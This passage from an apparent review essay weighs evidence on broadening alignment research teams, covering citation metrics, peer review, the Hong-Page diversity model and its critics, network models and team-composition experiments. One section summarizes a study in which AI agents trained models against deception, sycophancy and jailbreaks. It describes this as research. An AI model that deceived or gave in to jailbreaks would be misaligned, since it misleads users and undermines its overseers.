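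Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper but not why, since people also cite papers to criticize them or because everybody else does. A paper that spans two fields has two sets of potential readers, so it could collect more citations without being better. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the citation advantage of teams with varied expertise became clear only after ten years, and most alignment papers are younger than that.

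Disruption scores are meant to measure a paper's originality by looking at what later papers cite. They run from -1 to 1, and a paper scores high if most of the papers that cite it do not also cite its references, which suggests that readers treat it as a new starting point. But readers can leave out the older work for other reasons. If a team brings a standard statistical method into medicine, doctors may cite the team's paper but not the earlier statistical work, making the paper look more original than it is. This error is especially likely with papers that cross fields. The result also depends on how a study measures breadth. Zheng and colleagues found higher disruption scores for papers by teams with more varied expertise, but no consistent pattern for papers with more varied references.

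Advocates of broadening often expect outsiders to contribute most by identifying new problems, which is the hardest contribution to score. *List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research*, a forum post meant to help people judge the value of such research, proposes topics from evolutionary biology, linguistics, cybernetics and several other fields. The author says that some entries only gesture at something that might be of interest. A suggestion becomes a contribution only when someone shows that the problem is real and that earlier researchers had not described it. Evidence that a narrower group studied the same system and missed the problem would be even better.

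Whether other people use a team's work is a more practical criterion. If developers run a team's safety test before every release, they evidently find it worth their time. But a large company's test will spread faster than a better one from a small university, and if broad teams are more common in large companies, their work may be used more for that reason alone.

The last criterion is whether a test or dataset is valid for the people studied, meaning that it measures what its makers intend when applied to those people. A politeness test that works well in English might give a good score to a chatbot that addresses an elderly stranger in Korean with verb endings suited to a small child. The other criteria might not reveal this error, because the test could still be reproducible, novel, popular and much cited. Checking validity takes people who know the language and setting well, so a narrow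 team may be unable to tell that its test has failed.

### Whose standards to apply

Researchers from different disciplines also disagree about what good research looks like. A machine learning researcher may dismiss a study based on twelve interviews, while an anthropologist may distrust claims about users from someone who has never spent time with them. A paper they write together can be valuable even if it falls short of each discipline's usual standard. Reviewers from each discipline may also be impressed only by the parts of the paper they don't understand.

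Veronica Boix Mansilla and colleagues, in *Quality assessment in interdisciplinary research and education* (2006), propose judging interdisciplinary work by whether it is consistent with existing knowledge in each discipline, balances the disciplines sensibly for its purpose, and advances understanding by combining them. Julie Thompson Klein's *Evaluation of Interdisciplinary and Transdisciplinary Research* (2008) reviews the literature and concludes that no single set of criteria suits every project, because projects have different goals. She also draws attention to how well a team integrates its members' knowledge and how its leaders manage the collaboration.

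A test of integration is to remove one discipline's contribution and see whether anything else has to change. If nothing does, the work is only multidisciplinary, even if each part is good.

*Defining and assessing research quality in a transdisciplinary context* (Belcher et al., 2016) proposes judging projects that include people from outside universities on the principles of relevance, credibility, legitimacy and effectiveness. Legitimacy concerns whether the process was fair and took account of the participants' interests. It is worth scoring separately because a project can become fairer to its participants without producing better research.

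Explicit criteria may help reviewers understand each other. *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals* describes a session in which members of a funding panel reassessed four of their original proposals, this time using written criteria for interdisciplinarity. The criteria clarified what different members meant by the term and improved the discussion, while bibliometric indicators were of limited use. Four proposals were too few to show that the panel made better choices.

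### How reviewers treat interdisciplinary work

Any measure based on funding or publication also depends on how reviewers treat interdisciplinary work. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) is the best-known evidence that they mark it down. It analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants chose field codes from a list of 1,238 and gave a percentage to each one they chose. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to calculate a score between 0 (a single field) and 1 (an even mix of very distant fields). Their fitted curve implies a success rate of about 20.5% at a score of 0 and 14.7% at a score of 1. The decline remained after adjusting for the main field, the type of university and the number of lead investigators.

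This score describes the project, and a single researcher can propose a project that spans several fields. The score's correlation with the number of lead investigators was only 0.09. The study therefore shows that broad projects did worse, but not necessarily that broad teams did. The cause is also uncertain. Bromham and colleagues mention reviewers who cannot assess every part of a proposal, but they accept that broad proposals may differ in quality. Bammer (2016), in *Is Peer Review an Achilles Heel for Interdisciplinary Work?*, takes that possibility seriously and wants interdisciplinary researchers to specify what makes such work good or poor.

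How a funder organizes its reviewing may affect how broad proposals score. COST, a European funder of research networks, has no panels and matches reviewers to the research areas each proposal names. Information Matters' *Not the uglier version of anyone giving fair chances to interdisciplinary research* (2022) summarizes a study of COST that found a proposal's breadth had no effect on its score. This fits the idea that disciplinary panels cause the penalty in Australia, but the two funders also support different kinds of work.

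Xiang and colleagues examined decisions on 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 mostly physical-science journals between 2018 and 2022, including many rejections. They measured the breadth of a manuscript's topic from its title and abstract, and the breadth of its knowledge base from its references. A topic one standard deviation broader than average was associated with a 1.2-percentage-point lower chance of acceptance, while references one standard deviation broader were associated with a 0.9-point higher chance. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, or listed under several subjects, were more favorable to both kinds of breadth.

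According to the abstract, manuscripts on broad topics did not fare worse if their references were also broad. The published coefficients only partly support this. A manuscript one standard deviation above average in both topic and reference breadth has a better chance than an average manuscript, by about one percentage point. But between two manuscripts with equally broad references, the one with the broader topic does worse unless the references are more than about 2.3 standard deviations broader than average.

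These effects are small, but the study may underestimate them. Xiang and colleagues could measure breadth only for manuscripts they found in a public database, so they missed rejected papers that nobody posted elsewhere. If reviewers do hold broad papers to a higher standard, the broad papers that get published will be better on average than broad papers as a whole, and studies of published papers will overstate the benefits of broadening.

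Researchers closer to AI report similar difficulties. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey about publishing interdisciplinary work in software engineering, 14 participants described reviewers who lacked the necessary expertise, and one described reviewers from different disciplines who asked for conflicting revisions. People who have had a hard review have some reason to blame the reviewers, so the survey is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does. *Seven recommendations for scientists, universities, and funders to embrace interdisciplinarity* suggests giving reviewers from a single discipline specific criteria when nobody with broader experience is available.

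### Applying the criteria to alignment

Average scores can be misleading in alignment research. Navaie argues that alignment researchers must show what a system will not do even under pressure, so that the 0.1% of cases where it fails may be more informative than the 99.9% where it passes. A team that finds one rare, dangerous failure may have achieved more than a team that raises the average by two points.

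Some alignment failures do have public tests, so contributors working on them can be compared fairly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, comes close to providing a template. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each agent proposed a way to train a small open model and ran the training for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result.

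The score is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closes. If a model starts at 40% and reaches 70%, the method has closed half the gap. The evaluator combines several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and none on another scores zero. It also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities. Another test, which the agents never see, checks whether the improvement carries over.

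Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers and scored them in the same way. Each researcher had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours per idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on each. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

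The contest between people and machines was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. If one group submits 150 ideas and an equally good group submits 4, the best idea will come from the larger set about 97% of the time.

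The design has advantages for comparing people of different backgrounds. Everyone works on the same problem under the same rules. The human researchers submitted written proposals that Chen and colleagues carried out for them, so a psychologist who cannot program would not be at a disadvantage. But the study did not report results by discipline or culture, and its entry requirements selected people who already worked in the field. It also had only about four ideas per failure. Scores cannot rank contributors when most of them get zero, and for three of the seven failures no human idea both passed the abilities check and scored above zero.

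A version of the study that tested broadening might randomly assign people to pairs, some with two alignment engineers and others with an engineer and a psychologist, and give every pair the same time and number of attempts. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) would take about 64 pairs of each kind. At the study's rate of $150 an hour for eight hours, paying the 256 participants would cost about $307,000, which is a lot for a single experiment but not for a large AI company.

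Even this experiment would miss some of the most important contributions. The organizers choose the ten failures in advance, so a pair that noticed an eleventh would get no credit. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures as a weakness of their approach, because without a test there is nothing to improve. The tests can also be narrow. Their tests for social bias draw on a well-known study of racial discrimination against job applicants in the United States, and a method could do well on them without reducing bias about caste in India. Organizers could add a task in which each pair looks for failures that the tests miss, and have independent researchers confirm them.

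Two of the study's side experiments give reason not to treat variety or novelty as success. In one, teams of five agents worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something harmful. Some teams started from five different human ideas, others from a single shared idea or from none. The five ideas made the early proposals more varied, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts and the final results were no better. In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as surprising. The winning methods became more novel, but in open-ended tests of the model's behaviour, results were much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. All the human ideas came from safety researchers, so neither experiment shows what people from other fields would add.

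### A checklist

A reader can put these questions to any study that reports a benefit, or a cost, from broadening:

- What narrower team is the comparison, and did it have as many people, as much money and as many attempts?
- Did chance decide who joined which team, or could better teams have attracted more varied members?
- Does the study measure differences in discipline, culture or demography, and within a team, across a field or among raters?
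- Are the measures of breadth and of output really separate?
- Does the outcome show that the research was correct, useful or valid for the people concerned, or only that others noticed it?
- Who judged the work, by which discipline's standards, and did they know who had done it?
- Can anyone point to something in the output that changed because of what the added people knew?
- How closely does the task resemble alignment or AI ethics research?

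## What formal models of diverse groups show

A fair comparison of broad and narrow teams is expensive to run with real people but takes almost no money in a formal model. The modeller can build two groups that differ in a single respect and run them a thousand times. However, the members of these groups are numbers or short programs, so a model shows how a group would perform if its members differed in the way the modeller describes. Researchers still have to check whether real people differ in that way.

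### Averaging estimates

Suppose that several people estimate a quantity and the group adopts their average. The diversity prediction theorem is an equation for how wrong that average will be:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)²

Here θ is the true value, sᵢ is person i's estimate, n is the number of people and c is the average estimate. The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the mean squared error of the individuals, and the second is the variance of their estimates, or how widely they spread around c. The theorem follows from writing each person's error as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it and averaging over everyone. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average add up to zero.

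Three pairs of people who estimate a quantity whose true value is 50 show how the terms trade off:

| Estimates | Average | Squared error of the average | Mean individual squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 58 and 62 | 60 | 100 | 104 | 4 |
| 20 and 100 | 60 | 100 | 1,700 | 1,600 |

The first pair's errors cancel. The third pair has 400 times the variance of the second, but its average is just as wrong because the individual errors grew by the same amount as the variance. Variance therefore helps only if individual error does not rise with it.

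Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, describes the roles of ability and diversity in the diversity prediction theorem as asymmetric. Because the variance of the estimates cannot be negative, the error of the group's average estimate is never larger than the average error of its members. A group of accurate people is therefore guaranteed a fairly accurate average, while a group with widely spread estimates is not.

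IBM uses the theorem to argue for diverse AI teams. It claims that all predictive models are more accurate when they incorporate diverse human intelligence and experience, and that this claim "has empirical validity". IBM summarizes the theorem as showing that a crowd's error is small when its diversity is large, but the third pair contradicts this. The theorem also cannot provide empirical support, because it is algebra that holds for any list of numbers. It applies only to averages of numerical guesses, so it does not cover a team's decision about which languages to include in a training dataset.

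### Shared errors

IBM also mentions a more useful idea, that a crowd does better when its members' predictions are negatively correlated, so that one person tends to guess too high when another guesses too low. A second formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that n people are equally good at estimating something. Each person's error has variance σ², nobody leans systematically high or low, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then:

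σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With ten people, the variance of the average error is 0.55σ² if ρ is 0.5 and 0.28σ² if ρ is 0.2. Adding people helps less and less, because the variance can never fall below ρσ². Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 (0.47σ²) therefore do better than any number of people with a correlation of 0.5.

The formula also helps with the choice between hiring a philosopher and hiring another engineer. If four engineers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.625σ². A fifth engineer reduces this to 0.60σ², while an equally accurate philosopher whose errors are unrelated to theirs reduces it to 0.44σ². She would still be as useful as the fifth engineer if her error variance were five times theirs. Above about 5.6 times, including her would make the average less accurate than that of the four engineers alone.

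This is a strong argument for broadening a team, as long as the philosopher's errors are unrelated to the engineers'. The algebra doesn't show that they are, and all five people may have read the same books and trusted the same flawed dataset. ρ has to be measured, which researchers have tried to do with programmers.

### Searching for solutions

Much research involves searching for the best solution rather than averaging several. A team that wants to make a chatbot more honest, for example, needs the best training method anyone can find, and the mean of several methods may not even make sense. Hong and Page (2004) modelled this kind of search in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

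Their model has 2,000 points on a ring. Each point is a possible solution with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver, or agent, is an ordered list of three different step sizes from 1 to 12, which makes 1,320 possible agents. For example, the agent (3, 7, 12) might start at point 100. It first checks point 103. If that point has a higher value, the agent moves there and tries its next step, 7, from the new position. If not, it stays at 100 and checks 107. It keeps cycling through its three steps until none of them leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value of its stopping points across all 2,000 starting points.

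The agents in a group search in turn. The first continues until it is stuck, the second starts from there, and so on around the group until no member can improve the solution. Hong and Page compared the ten agents with the highest individual scores with ten random ones, and summarized their results as "diversity trumps ability". Over 50 trials, the best agents averaged 92.56 as a group and the random agents 94.53. With steps of up to 20 instead of 12, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08.

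A group gets stuck only at a point from which none of its members' steps leads higher, so having more different steps makes it less likely to get stuck. On any one ring, the best agents tend to share the steps that work well there. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. On one ring, all nine of the best agents had both 4 and 12 among their steps, and together they had only five different step sizes. Nine random agents would have about eleven of the twelve possible step sizes. This gives them roughly twice as many ways to leave a dead end, and each agent can build on a solution that another could not improve. Page, in *Making the Difference*, calls this benefit of combining tools superadditivity.

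The random agents were also nearly as good individually as the best agents, although IBM cites the study as showing that diverse groups of "low-ability" problem solvers can win. In a representative run, the best of all the agents scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. The ten random agents averaged 85.6, only 1.5 points below the ten best.

The random group's lead fell from about 2.0 points with ten agents to 0.9 with twenty, because even the twenty best agents have a fair variety of steps among them.

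### Thompson's criticism and the replies

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the logic of their experiment. It assumes that no agent makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, and that whenever a solution is not the best, at least one agent can improve it. It also assumes that one agent is better on average than all the others. Under these conditions, there is some group size at which a random group outperforms a group of the best agents.

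The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is trivial. Her example has six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws pick a random group, which will almost certainly include all six agents. Another 10,000 throws produce a larger pool, from which the fifty best are chosen. Agent 1, the best of the six, will have come up far more than fifty times, so the "best" group is fifty copies of Agent 1. In this model, fifty copies of an agent do no better than one, so the theorem compares the best agent alone with a group that contains the best agent and all the others.

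The proof requires the copies, but an employer cannot hire the same applicant more than once, so the theorem is useless as hiring advice. Thompson quotes Page's suggestion that an employer who picks two hundred people from thousands should keep the theorem in mind, but the theorem applies to groups that will generally be much larger than the original pool. Thompson also found that the theorem as published is false unless every solution has a different value. Romaniega, who lists ten assumptions behind the theorem, adds that its random group always agrees unanimously on the correct solution, which real committees usually don't do.

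Thompson also objected to the computer experiment, arguing that if diversity explains the random group's success, a group with the maximum possible diversity should do even better. She built such groups using Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the experiment shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

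Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that Thompson's criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and that she did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. However, he found considerable value in her discussion of randomness. Grim and colleagues add that the gap in the theorem is easy to repair, and that Page had already included an assumption sufficient to repair it in a 2007 book.

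The repaired theorem is valid, as Kuehn says, but proving this does not answer Thompson's main complaint, which was that the theorem has almost no content. Her objection to the experiment is weaker. Hong and Page's measure compares two agents position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different even though they get stuck at the same points. With steps of up to 20, ten agents can have the maximum diversity score while using only ten different steps between them, whereas ten random agents would use about sixteen. Grim and colleagues built groups non-randomly to cover as many different steps as possible, and these did significantly better than random groups. Diversity in the steps a group covers does seem to explain the result, but Hong and Page measured diversity badly.

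### When experts do better

In Hong and Page's model, each problem is a ring of independent random numbers, so the steps that work best on one ring are no more likely than any others to work on another. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" agents are just the luckiest. A real expert should also do well on new questions in the same field. For example, someone who accurately judged the fuel efficiency of last year's cars should be able to judge this year's.

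To model such expertise, Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother by giving random values only to some points and drawing straight lines between them, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random points. An agent that did well on one smooth ring now tended to do well on others. The best agents nearly always included a step of 1, which climbs a slope without overshooting the top. As the rings became smoother, the best agents also came to use a step of 12, which can jump across a valley.

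Grim and colleagues confirmed the original result on fully random rings, where the random group beat the group of the best agents in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Above a smoothing factor of 4, the group of the best agents had a consistent but tiny lead. At a factor of 6, it scored 0.760 and the random group scored 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

At a smoothing factor of 8, the random group regained the lead when agents could use steps of up to 24. It also benefited from a "tournament", in which all members search from the same point at once and the group adopts the best result before the next round. Groups that mixed top performers with random agents did better in many respects than groups of either kind alone.

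Whether these results favour broader alignment teams depends on what alignment problems are like. When engineers adjust how strictly a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, a small change usually has a small effect, and experience with one chatbot probably helps with the next. Searching for a new way to detect deception may be much more like searching a random ring. Nobody has measured this, so people can choose the version of the model that suits them. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models cannot provide reliable evidence of when it does.

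Whether diversity or ability matters more also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarizes earlier research as showing that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. Alignment research includes both kinds of task.

### Agreeing too early

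Agents on Hong and Page's ring see the exact value of every point they check, but researchers usually have only noisy evidence and can settle on the wrong answer through bad luck. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). The scientists in his model start with different opinions and choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist uses the method she currently thinks is better, shares her results with her contacts and updates her opinion on all the evidence she has seen.

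Only people who use the new method produce evidence about it, so a group could abandon a better method too early. Suppose the new method works 55% of the time and the old one works 50% of the time. In ten trials, the new method has about a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. If everyone sees this result and gives up on the new method, nobody will collect the evidence that could correct the mistake.

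Zollman found that communities in which everyone shares results with everyone else reach agreement faster, but are more often wrong, than communities in which each scientist hears from only two neighbours. When communication is limited, an unlucky result discourages fewer people, and those who haven't heard it keep testing. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he showed that strong initial opinions can have the same effect, because stubborn scientists also keep testing. But when communication is limited and opinions are extreme, the community may never agree. The diversity has to last long enough for good evidence to accumulate, and then give way to agreement.

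Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, use research on peptic ulcers to illustrate the danger. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on that hypothesis nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept pursuing it, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren produced the evidence that eventually proved it right. A single case can't show how often dissent is useful, though, since historians rarely write about dissenters who were wrong.

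Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) tested Zollman's result under a wider range of assumptions and found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, small samples or only a small difference between the methods. In the example above, with 1,000 trials instead of ten, the chance that the better method succeeds less than half the time falls below 0.1%, so there is little need to limit communication to protect against misleading results. Some alignment questions look hard in this sense, such as whether a training method makes deception slightly rarer in a model that seldom deceives.

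In simulations from *Better than best* (Wu, 2024), agents who switch to a randomly chosen better solution can outperform agents who always copy the best one they know of. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) examines how diverse agents should be arranged in a network. Mixing agents of different ability worked best over any length of time. But when agents differed in knowledge, keeping similar agents together worked best in the long run, because it preserved the differences between groups.

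This last result complicates the view that every alignment team should include several disciplines. If disciplines are like the bodies of knowledge in the model, a field might do better in the long run with separate teams of economists, of anthropologists and of engineers than with teams that all have the same mix. The field as a whole would still have to include many disciplines, and the teams would eventually have to learn from each other.

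### Trust and conformity

In the models so far, diversity means different methods, knowledge or opinions. In *Diversity, Trust, and Conformity* (2022), Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel ask whether demographic diversity could help even if social groups did not differ in any of these ways. Their simulation extends Zollman's model by placing scientists in different social groups. They examine two tendencies that psychologists have observed: people may give less weight to evidence from members of another group, and may feel less pressure to conform to what those members do.

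In certain circumstances, mixed communities did better. Members of a uniform community trust each other readily and want to fit in, so an early mistake can spread quickly. In a mixed community, some people stay unconvinced longer and keep testing the alternative. This is a precise version of the mechanism that Fazelpour and Fleisher describe, in which mixed groups scrutinize claims more carefully even if their members think alike.

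The simulation's result does not depend on women or Nigerians thinking differently about neural networks, so it avoids the weakest step in many arguments for diversity. But the benefit comes from distrust, which also has drawbacks. If two groups ignored each other completely, each would have only half the evidence. The benefit presumably also depends on the problem being hard, because it comes from slower agreement.

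### Groups of AI systems

Singer and Garzino Demo apply these formal models to AI systems. They argue that developers should build communities of different models that work together instead of trying to build a single superintelligent model. They expect such a community to consider more hypotheses and be slower to settle on a misleading answer. It could also have some members that stay close to the evidence and others that take risks, a combination that is difficult to achieve in one researcher or model.

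Singer and Garzino Demo also claim that AI communities would avoid much of the friction that diversity causes in human groups. They say that models with different architectures or training data do not have interpersonal conflicts, and that disagreements between them use only computing power, often a negligible amount.

Part of their argument relies on a generous reading of Hong and Page. Singer and Garzino Demo write that Hong and Page proved that diverse groups can be expected to outperform groups of experts on sufficiently difficult problems. Yet in the 2019 study with Grim, Singer called it a mistake to use the model as a general argument for diversity over expertise. Restricting the claim to difficult problems does not remove the conflict, because every ring in the 2019 study counted as difficult by Hong and Page's definition, including the smooth ones on which the best performers won.

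The claim about friction is plausible as far as hurt feelings go, but Singer and Garzino Demo do not test it. Diversity among AI agents also may not last without friction. In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, the variety in the agents' early proposals soon disappeared. In Fazelpour and Steel's simulation, reluctance to trust members of another group preserves alternatives. A developer who removed all friction might have to restore some, for example by limiting which agents can see each other's results. Singer and Garzino Demo similarly propose separate groups of agents that do not always communicate directly.

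Correlated errors are another difficulty. Singer and Garzino Demo warn that when a model criticizes its own reasoning, the critics it imagines will have the same gaps in their knowledge that its training data left in its own. This warning also applies to their claim that copies of one model can provide the benefits of diverse perspectives if given different roles, such as an economist and a political theorist. If the copies learned the same false statistic, both may repeat it. Models with different training data and architectures, which Singer and Garzino Demo also recommend, are more likely to make different mistakes, although their developers may still have used much of the same text from the internet.

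### From modelled differences to real people

A model can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions it works. Hong and Page's experiment provides a clear counterexample to the assumption that the best group must consist of the best individuals, and one is enough to disprove it. Later models similarly show where the slogan that diversity trumps ability fails.

A formal model cannot show that ethnicity, nationality or discipline corresponds to the differences it represents. Hong and Page distinguish "functional diversity", meaning differences in how people represent and solve problems, from "identity diversity", which covers differences in demographics, culture and training. Their result applies only to functional diversity. They find it plausible that the two are linked, but warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. On policy, Grim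 and colleagues similarly argue that Hong and Page's result does not show that gender diversity will improve science, just as their own results on smooth rings do not show that it will hinder science.

Hong and Page also ignore the difficulty of communication. They suggest that a firm could reduce this difficulty by hiring people who represent problems in similar ways but search for solutions differently. Such people are easier to find within one discipline than across several. Two engineers may share a vocabulary but favour different algorithms, whereas a lawyer and an engineer may disagree about what the problem is.

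The models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution. All the agents on the ring see the same value at each position, and all of Zollman's scientists want the method that succeeds more often. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that scientists with the same evidence may still disagree about how good an approach is. In alignment research, such disagreement is often the main reason for including people from other cultures. If a Confucian philosopher and a liberal one disagree about whether a chatbot should encourage a teenager to defy her parents, they are judging the answers by different standards. Models of search cannot show which of them is right or whether the research would be better with both.

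For technical questions, where people agree on what counts as an error, researchers could measure whether people from different fields miss different errors. They could ask lawyers and engineers to review the same hundred chatbot conversations separately, then record which faults each person misses. If two engineers miss the same faults much more often than an engineer and a lawyer do, the correlation formula gives a reason to hire the lawyer.

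## What experiments on team composition found

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) measured whether programmers from different groups make different errors. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program to predict people's maths test scores from biographical details on a job application, as an automated hiring tool might. Each program made predictions for 20,000 new people, for a total of about 8.2 million predictions. These people had taken the test in an international survey of adult skills, so Cowgill and colleagues could check every prediction against a real score.

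About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. The others were freelancers in the United States who had an average of about four years' experience.

### Biased data and shared errors

A computer assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

- biased training data, from a sample that was unrepresentative in a realistic way
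- representative training data
- the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample

Cowgill and colleagues also varied the rewards for accuracy. They measured discrimination by giving the programs pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's gender and comparing the predictions.

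Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data also worked longer and responded more to the rewards, and this extra effort accounted for about a third of the benefit of better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

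The engineers who understood the paper may have been better programmers, since understanding was not randomly assigned. Still, the result is discouraging for a company that hopes to bring in outside knowledge by giving its engineers something to read. A paper on sampling is much closer to an engineer's training than one on, say, discrimination law.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased programs. This version of the test measured how strongly a person unconsciously links gender with careers. The results count against the idea that members of a disadvantaged group will notice bias against it and remove it. They count less against standpoint theory, which does not expect group membership to bring insight by itself. The experiment was also a weak test for some groups, because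 only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, or about 20 people spread over four conditions.

However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, especially men. When Cowgill and colleagues averaged the predictions from a man's program and a woman's program, more of the errors cancelled out than when they averaged the predictions from two men's programs. The mixed average was therefore more accurate, even though the women's programs were no better than the men's.

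Their workshop paper does not give the size of this gain, which could be large or negligible. Suppose that two men's errors have a correlation of 0.6. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions would then give about 38% less error variance than averaging the two men's if the man's and woman's errors are uncorrelated, but only 6% less if their correlation is 0.5. The programs' raw errors can hardly be uncorrelated, although Cowgill and colleagues use that word for the information that the other gender adds. If someone slept badly before the maths test, every program will probably overestimate her score, whoever wrote it.

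Averaging also doesn't remove an error that everybody makes. If the training data make women look worse at maths than they are, and every engineer trusts the data, a mixed pair's average will be as biased as either program alone. Cowgill and colleagues report that averaging across groups improved the predictions, but they don't report that it reduced discrimination. Readers can easily confuse the two. VentureBeat misinterpreted the findings and later corrected the headline and text of its article on the study, but the corrected version still concludes that more diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases".

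Cowgill and colleagues randomized the data, the reminder, the guidance and the rewards, but they could not randomize the engineers' gender, so their conclusions about demographics are less firm. If more of the men had studied computer science and more of the women statistics, for instance, they might have made different errors because of their training. That would support mixing disciplines, but gender would only be a proxy for training.

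The engineers in the mixed "teams" also worked alone, and Cowgill and colleagues combined their finished predictions, so no one had to explain an idea or settle a disagreement. Their result shows what diversity can contribute when people don't have to work together. It applies most directly to work in which people make separate judgments that someone else combines, such as rating a chatbot's answers.

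The finding about shared errors also needs to be confirmed with other engineers. In the public part of their trial registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) planned to compare programmers from different demographic groups but did not mention correlated errors or averages across groups. A pattern that researchers did not plan to look for is more likely to be a fluke. In a CV from May 2026, Cowgill (2026) lists the study only as a 2020 conference paper, with no journal version published or under review.

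### A year in business

A few experiments have randomly assigned people to teams that had to cooperate, as most teams do. *The Impact of Gender Diversity on the Performance of Business Teams* (Hoogendoorn, Oosterbeek and van Praag, 2013) followed 550 first-year business students in Amsterdam who set up 45 real companies in teams of about twelve. Over one academic year, the teams sold shares, chose a product, marketed it, paid taxes and published an annual report. Hoogendoorn and colleagues set the share of women in each team, then filled the places by randomly assigning men and women from the same field of study.

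They obtained annual reports from 43 of the companies, whose sales averaged 838 euros. They also published each company's sales, from which one can calculate medians that a single very successful company cannot distort:

| Share of women in the team | Companies | Mean sales (euros) | Median sales (euros) | Mean profit (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 23 | 698 | 604 | −104 |
| 40% to 60% | 13 | 1,209 | 977 | 17 |
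| Over 60% | 7 | 609 | 455 | −116 |

The balanced teams did best on every measure. One of them sold 4,209 euros' worth of protective iPhone shields. Without that team, the group's mean falls to 959 euros, which is still well above the means of the other two groups.

Hoogendoorn and colleagues used a method that limits the influence of such outliers, and estimate that raising the share of women from 30% to 40% increased sales by about 225 euros. That is more than a quarter of average sales, from replacing roughly one man with a woman in a team of twelve. The estimate may overstate the true effect, because sales varied so much that a simple comparison of the 23 male-dominated teams with the 13 balanced ones could reliably detect only a gap of about 690 euros or more. In an experiment this small, a modest effect will usually reach statistical significance only if chance exaggerates it.

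The experiment provides little evidence about teams made up mostly of women. All the teams with more than 60% women came from one field, business languages, so their results may have more to do with what the students studied than with gender.

Hoogendoorn and colleagues tested whether the balanced teams did better because men and women had complementary skills, learned more from each other, had fewer conflicts or checked each other's work more closely. None of these factors was related to the share of women. They had reported in an earlier draft that members of mixed teams monitored each other more intensely, but the published analysis does not support this. Because the reason for the benefit is unknown, it is hard to predict where else it would occur.

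The random assignment ruled out some problems that affect studies of existing companies. For example, men and women in the student teams had similar education and experience. Hoogendoorn and colleagues contrast this with Norway, where women held 9% of board seats in listed companies in 2006 and a law required them to hold at least 40% by 2008. Three studies of this reform reached opposing conclusions. One found that it reduced companies' value, but attributed this to the new directors being younger and less experienced.

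### Ethnicity in the same companies

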